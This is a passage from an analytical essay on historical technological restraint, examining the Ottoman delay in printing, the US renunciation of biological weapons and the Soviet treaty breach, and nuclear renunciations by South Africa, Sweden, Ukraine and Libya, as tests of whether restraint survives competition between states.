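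Enforced bans usually leave evidence. The Ming sea ban led to prosecutions, and the Tokugawa rules on village guns led to licences, inspections and confiscations. The only evidence for Bayezid's decree is one sentence by Thevet, which other writers repeated, so the decree should not be listed as a successful technology ban.

### Cannon and presses

In 1560 the Habsburg ambassador Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq wrote that no nation was readier than the Turks to adopt foreign inventions such as cannon and mortars, yet they would not take up printing or public clocks. Coşgel and colleagues, drawing on the military historian Gábor Ágoston, write that the Ottomans first became acquainted with firearms in the 1380s. Janissaries were using them within a few decades, and by the mid-sixteenth century most carried them. The sultans also set up artillery units and hired foreign experts. General hostility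 to new or foreign things therefore can't explain why the Ottomans did not take up printing.

Hoffman's tournament model would predict the Ottomans' spending on guns, since the sultans had rivals worth fighting. A ruler without cannon could lose a fortress in a single campaign, but lacking a press posed no such immediate danger. Until the late seventeenth century, the Ottomans kept taking land from enemies who had printing presses. If the lack of printed maps and textbooks weakened Ottoman armies, it did so slowly, and historians can't easily separate its effect from those of money, leadership and troop numbers.

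Military defeat eventually helped bring in the press. The Ottomans lost a long war against the Habsburgs and their allies between 1683 and 1699 and another between 1716 and 1718. Sabev thinks these defeats made the court more willing to learn from Europe, and Müteferrika got his permit nine years after the second war ended. In 1797 the state founded a new Imperial Press at its school of military engineering. Başaran explains that it did so mainly because it urgently needed textbooks.

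The Ottomans' rivals could have exploited a weakness in artillery, but they had no quick way to exploit the lack of a press. Calling the empire insulated from competition in printing would save the insulation hypothesis only by judging insulation after seeing the outcome. A narrower version of the hypothesis would cover only technologies whose absence an enemy can quickly exploit to defeat a state. The Ottoman case does not test that version, but it counts against the broader idea that a state soon suffers in competition with others if it neglects any useful invention.

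## Biological and nuclear weapons given up by exposed states

An enemy can exploit a missing weapon much faster than a missing printing press, so the hardest tests of the insulation hypothesis are states that gave up weapons while armed rivals kept theirs. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, during the Cold War. South Africa built six nuclear devices and then dismantled them, and Sweden stopped before building any. People who think disarmament is dangerous usually cite Ukraine, which gave up nuclear weapons, and Libya, which gave up equipment for making them, because both were later attacked.

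### The American decision of 1969

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that it would destroy its stocks and limit its work to defensive research. American and foreign reporters watched the destruction, which finished in 1972 (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The National Cancer Institute took over some of the laboratories.

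Zilinskas quotes the judgement of Nixon's officials that biological weapons "lacked military usefulness". Disease takes days to disable a soldier, and an attacker can't be sure where the wind will carry it or whether it will spread back to his own side. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, later recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

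Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the administration, also argued that biological weapons were cheaper than nuclear ones, so poorer countries could afford them. If American research showed other countries how to make them, the United States would lose part of its nuclear advantage.

These judgements date from 1969, before anyone in Washington knew what the Soviet Union would do, so they were not made up later to defend the insulation hypothesis. But they make the case a weak test of that hypothesis, because although the United States had a hostile and heavily armed rival, it also had a stronger weapon to fall back on and thought it was giving up little.

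### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already dropped its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union objected at first but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, submitted to the US Congress, that American and Soviet negotiators then cut the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections.

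Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. By Leitenberg's count, the programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, run by three ministries and Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name only. Seven or eight of the plants were kept ready to start production if the leadership expected a major war.

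Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with Leitenberg, traces its expansion partly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised Soviet leaders and wanted money to help the country's biology catch up. The field had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential backer.

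Ovchinnikov's main ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme and feared that the Americans would apply genetic engineering to weapons. The Soviet Union also had a 4,300-kilometre border with China to defend, and the two countries had fought there in 1969. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them largely to the generals. He told colleagues in 1971 that they had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and continue their military programmes.

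Many senior Soviet officers shared the doubts of Nixon's advisers and saw little need for biological weapons when their country's nuclear arsenal was growing. But the programme was so secret that few of them knew about the plan to expand it, and fewer could object. Nixon, by contrast, ordered a review in which sceptics could speak.

Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still secretly at work. The FBI and the American army had made this easier to believe. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent until mid-1971 to pass Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme.

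Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the false reports did not affect the decision to break the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a more cautious view from his book with Zilinskas, that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. The deception does not appear in the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained, but those papers begin only in 1986. Destroying weapons in front of reporters can't prove that no others exist, and without inspectors the United States had no good way to reassure an opponent who expected it to cheat.

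In 1979 a leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Firm evidence of a biological weapons program came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

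Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders, ministers and diplomats pressed Moscow about the programme as many as fifteen times. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators obstructed the talks on arranging the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programmes opened up the civilian sites. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

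### Why the renunciation survived

The American renunciation of biological weapons survived its first twenty years partly because Washington did not know how badly the Soviet Union was cheating. After 1989, the United States learned the scale of the Soviet programme and still did not restart its own.

Nuclear deterrence explains most of this. A Soviet commander who planned a large biological attack had to expect nuclear retaliation, whether or not the Americans had biological weapons. The Soviet Union also could not deliver its biological weapons to the American mainland, apart from Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the likely targets were China and NATO's forces in Europe, so America's allies bore more of the risk than Americans.

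The Soviet Union gained no territory or concessions from its years of cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. It couldn't use secret weapons to frighten opponents who didn't know about them, and revealing the weapons would have exposed the breach of the treaty. A state that gives up a weapon loses out to a rival only if the rival can turn its extra weapons into an advantage, and the Soviet Union never found a way to do so. The result might have been different if biological weapons had been as decisive as the musket was in New Zealand, or if the United States had not had nuclear weapons.

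### The treaty in 2025 and 2026

Almost every state has now joined the treaty. Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025, according to *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (Zanders, 2025). But members still disagree about whether all of them obey it. The US State Department's 2025 compliance report concluded that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (Radio Free Asia, 2025). The report also raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China (Washington Times, 2025). These are one government's findings about its rivals, and the United States was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. Without inspections, nobody can publicly settle whether the findings are correct.

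Members negotiated for years over a binding agreement on verification, until the talks collapsed in 2001. They set up a new working group in 2022. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports from Geneva by the researcher Richard Guthrie, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's draft text in August 2026. Any of them can withdraw its agreement if the whole document fails. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

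The most important question for verification, whether any future arrangements could be legally binding, remains unresolved. American delegates questioned that wording in August. Members also disagree about exports. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

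Italy's ambassador, who chaired the conference that created the group, warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will follow in 2027. Even if the group fully succeeds, there would be no inspections, because the draft's verification provisions mainly set up another group to discuss the subject.

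Guthrie thinks the treaty is a large part of why biological weapons spread less widely than people feared. This is plausible, since a government that starts a programme now has to hide it from its own scientists and the rest of the world. But most treaty members never wanted the weapon, and the reasons that persuaded Nixon to give it up would have put off many of them even without a treaty.

### How many states have turned back from the bomb

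Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint than biological ones because hardly anyone doubts their power to deter. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), the political scientist Philipp Bleek counted 31 countries that had at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapon. Seventeen of them had launched programmes and ten had acquired weapons, most recently North Korea, which first tested a device in 2006.

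So 21 of the 31 had not acquired a weapon. That count, like Maas's wider catalogue of abandoned technologies, suggests that restraint is common, but fourteen of the 21 never went beyond exploring, which may have meant little more than a few studies or a secret committee. The 21 also include Iran, whose outcome is undecided. Only seven countries launched a programme without getting a weapon, and only South Africa built weapons of its own and then gave them all up.

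### South Africa

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa to cancel the test. South Africa sealed the test shafts but continued its weapons program. By 1989 it had six complete devices and parts for a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, the country's last white president, later said the whole program had cost less than 800 million rand.

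The United Nations imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977 because of apartheid, the white minority government's system of racial rule. South African troops were fighting in Angola against a government that had Soviet weapons and, by 1988, about 50,000 Cuban soldiers. No outside power had promised to defend South Africa.

Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation in the 1990s, described a three-stage nuclear strategy. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If it was threatened with a large attack, it would privately tell the United States and other Western powers. If they still did not help, it would announce that it had the bomb or test one. The devices were therefore mainly a way to get protection from Western governments, which South African leaders hoped would intervene to prevent a nuclear war.

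In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed that Cuban troops would leave Angola and that Namibia, which South Africa had controlled, would become independent. The Berlin Wall fell the next year. De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon decided to end the nuclear weapons programme. After a formal order in February 1990, technicians dismantled the devices, melted down the uranium and shredded the design documents. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

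De Klerk kept all of this secret until he told parliament on 24 March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been inspecting the country's nuclear material since 1991, then sent weapons experts to the sites. They interviewed staff, compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the remaining uranium, and watched workers fill in the test shafts. The agency reported later that year that it had found no sign of any missing device or material. Because South Africa had destroyed the design papers, the agency depended on the production records and South African cooperation.

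De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed a deterrent once the Soviet and Cuban threat had gone. Critics suspect that he also wanted to keep the bomb from the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win any free election. He had legalised the ANC in the same month as the dismantling order, so the timing fits both explanations. His government also wanted sanctions to end, and giving up the bomb helped to achieve that.

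South Africa built its nuclear weapons when its rulers felt exposed and gave them up within about two years of the settlement in Angola, much as the hypothesis predicts. The end of the threat had the same effect as insulation. Inspection didn't protect the country, but it let other governments believe the renunciation, whereas Nixon's reporters could not convince the Soviet Union of the American one. South Africa also kept its enriched uranium, under inspection, which left it partly able to build weapons again.

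### Sweden

Sweden began nuclear weapons research soon after Hiroshima. It had reactors, its own uranium and a strong arms industry, and the Soviet Union was just across the Baltic. In 1954 its supreme commander publicly asked for the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and in 1958 parliament approved only research into protection against nuclear attack. In practice, that research let scientists keep the option open for several more years.

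Support for Swedish nuclear weapons then faded, partly because they would have taken money from aircraft and tanks, and partly because some officers began to think that a small arsenal would attract a Soviet nuclear strike instead of preventing one. Opposition within the governing party also grew. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, ratified it in 1970 and ended its remaining weapons work over the next couple of years.

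Sweden was officially neutral, but it had quietly prepared to receive Western help in a war. Under a secret American policy paper of 1960, the United States was to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Even without seeing the paper, Swedish planners could guess that Washington would not want Soviet bases on the Norwegian border.

Sweden was therefore only partly insulated. It spent half a century beside the Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, without nuclear weapons or a treaty ally, and was not attacked. It counted on unwritten protection that nobody could be sure would hold. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Sweden applied to join NATO rather than reopen its nuclear programme, and it became a member in 2024.

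### Security guarantees

A security guarantee, a stronger state's promise of protection, can substitute for a weapon that the protected state gives up, but that state may seek the weapon again if the protection weakens. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea in 1971, a third of its force there, President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme. He also tried to buy a plant from France that could have supplied plutonium. He cancelled the purchase in 1976 after American officials warned him that it would endanger the whole security relationship.

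Taiwan had less to rely on, because its defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980. It continued secret nuclear work until 1988, when a senior official defected with evidence and Washington made Taiwan shut the programme down. Since then Taiwan has gone without nuclear weapons while facing a nuclear-armed China that claims its territory. It relies for protection on the sea and on an American commitment that Washington deliberately keeps vague. This arrangement has lasted almost forty years, but how much the commitment deters China depends on whether China expects the United States to intervene.

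Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of nuclear weapons without an outside power guaranteeing their security. Both had military governments that ran nuclear programmes outside international inspection in the 1970s and 1980s. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents visited each other's secret plants, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint agency through which each inspects the other's sites.

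The nuclear agreement between Argentina and Brazil has lasted 35 years even though the two neighbours are within easy reach of each other, which counts against the insulation hypothesis. How strongly it counts depends on how much danger they posed to each other. They had not fought since the nineteenth century, and historians still argue over whether either government meant to build a bomb. Inspection can remove the fear that a neighbour is cheating, but it is much less useful against a neighbour that wants to attack anyway.

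### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and the last one left in 1996. In return, Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling, and a memorandum that Russia, Britain and the United States signed in Budapest in December 1994.

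The signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. If Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, they would go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. They did not promise to defend Ukraine militarily, and American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" would have implied a military commitment like NATO's. The Ukrainian text used a word that means guarantees.

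In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia would one day threaten it and no Western power would defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and many people think the war has proved him right.

The main objection is that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Moscow held the launch codes, and the long-range missiles were built to hit the United States, so many were poorly suited to targets in nearby Russia. The warheads also needed regular maintenance, which was done at plants in Russia. Ukraine was nearly bankrupt, and keeping the weapons would have lost it Western aid and perhaps provoked a Russian attack before it could use them.

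These points show that the choice was hard, but not that a Ukrainian bomb was impossible. Ukrainian factories had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, and its engineers could probably have taken control of some warheads or reused their material within a few years. We can only guess whether the country could have survived those years. Nuclear weapons might not have stopped the first, disguised stage of the Crimean operation, but they would have made the march on Kyiv much more dangerous for Russia.

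In 1994 Ukraine was protected by Russia's weakness and a promise that no country had committed to enforce militarily. Once Russia recovered, only the promise remained. Sweden had only an unwritten expectation of American help, but defending Sweden would clearly have served American interests. The United States saw no comparable interest in fighting for Ukraine in 2014.

### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi had wanted a nuclear bomb since the 1970s, and in the 1990s Libya began buying enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials secretly approached Britain and then the United States. That December Gaddafi publicly gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee, lifted most sanctions and restored diplomatic relations.

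In 2011 an uprising began in Libya, NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that the disarmament bargain was a trick to make Libya easier to attack, and North Korean officials have repeated the claim ever since.

Libya is a weaker example than Ukraine of a state giving up a weapon. Much of its nuclear equipment was still in crates, it had enriched almost no uranium, and it lacked the engineers to finish a weapon soon. Gaddafi also got what he bargained for during the seven years after the 2003 agreement. The rebellion that overthrew him began at home, where a nuclear weapon would have been of little use. But a weapon might well have kept NATO out, and without the bombing he would probably have retaken Benghazi. No one had promised to protect him, and the agreement did not stop his new partners from changing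 sides.

### Interest in the bomb after the attacks on Iran

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a larger war followed in 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapon, though it had enriched uranium well beyond what power stations need. In late April 2026 President Donald Trump was demanding that Iran get rid of 11 tons of enriched uranium and stop enriching, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, April 24–May 1, 2026* (2026). Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, April 20–27, 2026* (2026) summarises the view of William Burns, a former CIA director, that the war had left the Iranian government "battered but intact" and more hard-line.

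A government that feels threatened could take North Korea and Iran as a reason to finish a bomb or as a reason never to start one. North Korea finished its bomb and has not been bombed, while Iran stopped short and was attacked twice. But Iran was attacked because of its programme, and any such state is in the most danger between starting and finishing. North Korea got through those years with artillery in range of Seoul and China next door, and few other states have similar protection.

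Burns also thinks the war has frayed American alliances, and several allies had begun to doubt Washington before it started. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, the highest share the institute had recorded. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia, a long-standing American partner, signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan that September.

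Polls and speeches commit a government to little, and none of the three governments had announced a weapons programme by the end of 2025. Poland first talked to France about protection under French nuclear weapons, and Saudi Arabia first found another protector. Arranging a new protector is quicker than building a bomb and much less likely to provoke an attack. The recognised nuclear powers are putting more money into their own arsenals. The US Department of Energy asked for $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal year 2027, up from $24.2 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, those powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament in return for other countries' restraint.

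## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Japan has two rows because the shogunate banned large warships, whereas nobody clearly decided to stop improving the gun. The naval treaty of 1922 is an example of rivals restraining one another.

| Who held back, and what | Rivals able to exploit it | How soon | What they used instead | How long it lasted | How it ended | How secure the history is |
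|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, new gun designs | Western navies | about two centuries | matchlocks | about 240 years from 1615 | rearmament after 1853 | dates secure, but probably neglect |
| Japan, large warships | Western navies | about two centuries | small craft and shore guns | 218 years from 1635 | shogunate lifted the ban in 1853 | secure |
| Ming China, treasure fleets | Portugal, later Britain | 75 years for an ally, four centuries for China | canal barges and private ships | for good | no revival | orders secure, ship sizes disputed |
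| Ottoman Empire, Arabic-script printing | Habsburgs, Venice, Russia | slowly, if at all | scribes and imported books | until 1727 | sultan's permit | no text of a ban; a limit on non-Muslims likely |
| Naval powers, battleships | one another | a few years | cruisers and modernised ships | under 15 years from 1922 | Japan withdrew | secure |
| United States, biological weapons | Soviet Union | in a war | nuclear weapons | 57 years so far | continues | secure |
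| Sweden, nuclear weapons | Soviet Union, Russia | in a war | conventional forces, hope of American help | over 50 years so far | continues, now inside NATO | secure |
| Taiwan, nuclear weapons | China | in a war | the sea, a vague American commitment | 38 years so far | continues | fairly secure |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | none after 1988 | – | treaty membership | 36 years so far | continues | secure |
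| Argentina and Brazil, nuclear option | each other | some years | joint inspection | 35 years so far | continues | unclear whether either wanted a bomb |
| Ukraine, nuclear weapons | Russia | 18 years | written assurances | 30 years so far | continues, despite invasion | secure, but usefulness disputed |
| Libya, nuclear programme | Western powers | 7 years | trade and diplomatic relations | 8 years | government fell | secure |

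Sorting these cases fairly requires setting the rules first. Here, an actor counts as insulated if, when it made its decision, no hostile power could reach it with a large force, or a firm ally or another weapon was enough to deter one. Restraint counts as lasting if it held for thirty years.

| | Restraint lasted | Restraint did not last |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated | Japan's guns and ships, the Ming fleets after 1436, American biological weapons, South Africa | the Ming halts of 1421 and 1424 |
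| Exposed | Sweden, Argentina and Brazil, Ukraine, the Ottoman limit on Arabic type | the 1922 naval treaty, Maximilian's wheellock ban, Libya |

Taiwan is hard to place, because China probably could not have landed an army there in 1988 and might be able to now.

If the insulation hypothesis is right, no exposed actor should appear under "lasted", but four do. Sweden is the hardest to explain. Defenders of the hypothesis could say that the United States would have come to Sweden's aid, but Sweden had only an unwritten hope of that, not a firm ally, and loosening the rule to count it as insulated would be choosing the definition to suit the result. The other three cases count for less against the hypothesis, because Argentina and Brazil posed little danger to each other and no enemy could quickly profit from the Ottoman limit.

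Ukraine is included for a different reason. The hypothesis predicts that restraint ends when a country is no longer insulated from outside threats. But Ukraine has gone thirty years without nuclear weapons, and its restraint continued after Russia invaded because the warheads were already gone.

Most of the exposed actors whose restraint lasted made their decisions after 1945. Conquest has been rarer since then, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored its independence within seven months. A disarmed state in the sixteenth century could not expect such a rescue, so these cases may be better evidence about the period than about weapons.

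Exposed actors failed less dramatically than Diamond's account would suggest. In none of these cases did a neighbour conquer a state because it had renounced a weapon. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Cavalrymen in Maximilian's own tradition ignored his ban. Gaddafi fell to a rebellion that NATO joined.

### Restraint inside a country

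A government also has to make its own subjects comply. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, compares bans on products ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons. None of them was fully effective, but he finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply and out of sight, want it badly, and answer to several authorities.

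This explains some differences within Japan and China better than insulation does. A lord could hardly hide a shipyard building large warships, and the Tokugawa ban on them held. But a smith could make a matchlock in a back room, farmers needed guns to keep off boar, and hidden guns turned up all over the Kantō. In China, the treasure ships met all of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban, but the small boats that smugglers used met none of them, and smuggling continued for two centuries despite the sea ban.

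Sandberg also thinks bans restrict research and commerce more than they restrict the technology itself, because researchers and firms mostly work in the open and want to stay within the law. Tokugawa Japan fits this too, since old guns stayed in the villages while smiths had good reason not to show one another new designs.

### Competition and scale

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) offers a general theory behind the insulation hypothesis. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss each other's claims. Their usual alternative is constructivism, which explains technologies by the interests and beliefs of the people who made them. Dafoe argues that both views can be right, depending on the scale of analysis.

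People and politics can decide almost anything in a single court over ten years, but military and economic competition narrows the options over whole continents and centuries. Societies whose technology and institutions make them richer or stronger tend to expand, while the others copy them, lose ground or disappear. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism. It is a special case of a broader theory he calls sociotechnical selectionism, which also allows for constructivist explanations.

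The Ming fleets show the difference in scale. The emperor's age, eight, and officials' dislike of eunuchs mattered a great deal in 1435. But they did not keep armed foreign fleets out of Asian waters for good, because other countries had their own reasons to send them.

Scale matters because a larger area usually contains more rivals. Japan is a complicated case, because competition between its domains was fierce in 1560 but weak in the unified country of 1700. Once one ruler has defeated the others, a larger area can allow more freedom to restrict a technology than a small one.

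The theory is also hard to refute over long periods. If a state has gone fifty years without an advantageous weapon, a determinist can always say that the penalty has not arrived yet. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government planning for the next thirty years.

Maas raises another problem in his newsletter essay *No True Scotland*. He grants that farming states tended to overrun their less organised neighbours, but points out that peoples without a central bureaucracy also lived alongside empires and sometimes outlasted them, and that complicated supply chains could make a state more fragile. Anyone who judges which technologies mattered by looking at the survivors will miss these cases. Diamond's argument about Europe has the same problem. The European states that survived all had guns, but that alone doesn't show that the ones that vanished lacked them.

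### Maas's catalogue and the missing records

The dozen cases in the table would give a poor idea of how often restraint works if restraint were common and most of it had left no trace. Maas has gone further than anyone else in looking for other cases. He describes a list of about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation. It includes restraint that an actor chose alone, that several actors agreed on, and that outsiders imposed, and Maas rates the strength of each by his own judgement.

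Even this list may be too short, because proposals that nobody built end up as footnotes or leave no record. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas describes one such proposal, the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

*No True Scotland* borrows a comparison from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that may have been 400 feet tall or more, far taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning set them on fire and they burned down, so few people have heard of them. Abandoned weapons programmes are even easier to forget, because governments deliberately destroy the evidence. South Africa shredded its bomb designs, and without de Klerk's speech in 1993 historians might still be arguing about what the Kalahari test shafts were for.

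But missing records do not show that restraint is frequent. To estimate how often it happens, one would also need to know how many technologies governments seriously considered and then built, and nobody has that number. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because intelligence agencies and inspectors have spent decades looking for every programme. Maas puts the total at 31 to 38 programmes undertaken or considered, most of them abandoned. This is close to Bleek's count, and both include many programmes that were only studies.

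The catalogue also contains mistakes, including a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms that never existed. One wrong entry does little harm to a list of 160, but this one matters more than most because it appears to show a government suppressing a plainly useful weapon for centuries. The Tokugawa ban on large warships would be a sounder example. Sandberg is more careful and calls both the Chinese sea ban and the Ottoman ban on printing "highly debatable". But he repeats a starting date of 1423 for the Ottoman ban, about thirty years before Gutenberg printed his Bible.

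### Useless, too expensive, or held back

Many entries on such lists may not be cases of restraint. Commenting on Maas's essay, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether people dropped each technology for cultural and political reasons or because it didn't work well enough. He singled out the electric car, which Maas writes lost its early share of the American market because drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, who is surely closer to the truth on cars, replies that batteries were too poor, and that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

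Later readers can also be too quick to dismiss an abandoned weapon as unworkable, so the best check is to look at a country that went ahead with it. The nine states that have nuclear weapons show no sign of finding them useless, so the countries that stopped short gave up something useful. The Soviet Union went ahead with biological weapons and gained nothing from them, which suggests that Nixon gave up little. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and in October 2025 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had flown one for 14,000 kilometres. If it works, it has a longer range than ordinary missiles, but ordinary missiles could already reach the United States.

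This comparison doesn't work when every country abstains. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, and no one knows what another country might have done with them. Similarly, a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle. Sandberg notes that interest in such lasers seems low, so the ban may have succeeded partly because countries had little to give up.

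AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger of clearly valuable technologies that went unused: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The most striking is geoengineering, here meaning the release of particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.

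AI Impacts itself doubts how far these cases show restraint under temptation, because it is unclear who could have captured the value. This matters for the insulation hypothesis. Even if a technology is worth trillions to the world, selection against restraint is weak when the technology gives rivals no power over the countries that refuse it. A country that cooled the planet, for example, would also cool it for its rivals. Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum while France kept its reactors, and whatever this cost Italian households, it gave France no way to coerce Italy.

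### How long prohibitions last

Kevin Kelly looked for every official ban on a technology by a nation, religion or culture in the past thousand years, and reports in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that he found about 40. He plots how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and finds that later bans were shorter. The longest were on guns in Japan and exploration ships in Ming China, at three centuries each, followed by silk spinning in Italy, at two. Kelly argues that a ban lasts about as long as a technology would normally take to become obsolete, which is now much less time. In an earlier version, *The Futility of Prohibition*, on The Technium, he calls prohibitions "in effect postponements".

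Kelly's durations for his two longest bans are unreliable, because the Tokugawa shogunate lasted only 265 years and the Ming dynasty fell 208 years after it banned building deep-sea ships.

A more serious problem is that Kelly includes only bans that have ended. By 2010, a ban that began in 1700 could have lasted up to 310 years, but one that began in 1960 could have lasted only 50. His chart would therefore slope downward even if bans had not become shorter. It also leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention, which is still in force.

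Heninger writes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance to nuclear power from 1964, and to geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials from 1974. But these pauses are still going, so 50 years is only the approximate time since they began, and nobody knows how long they will last.

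### The hypothesis restated

The hypothesis as originally stated is too strong, because Sweden has kept its restraint without being clearly insulated. A more defensible version compares the warning time, from the first clear sign that a rival could exploit the restraint until the rival does serious harm, with the time the actor needs to reverse course by rebuilding the technology, buying it or finding a substitute. Restraint is fairly safe if the warning time is longer and the actor heeds the warning. If reversing course takes longer, the actor is gambling that nobody will attack.

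Japan's warning began with either the Phaeton in 1808 or Perry in 1853. British ships burned much of Kagoshima in 1863, so W was either 55 or 10 years. Modern rifles began arriving in large numbers in 1865, so R was about 12 years, counting from Perry. Japan was therefore slightly too late if the warning began in 1853, but had plenty of time and wasted most of it if the warning began in 1808.

Sweden would have needed several years to build a bomb, and a Soviet attack could have come within weeks. Sweden accepted that risk and so far has not been attacked. Ukraine took a similar risk and was invaded. This version of the hypothesis therefore predicts only a general pattern, in which actors with long warning and a quick way to return to the technology should keep their restraint more often, and suffer less for it, than actors without them. It cannot predict how any one case will turn out. A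 dozen cases are too few to test the pattern properly, especially when nobody can measure W until the harm has occurred.

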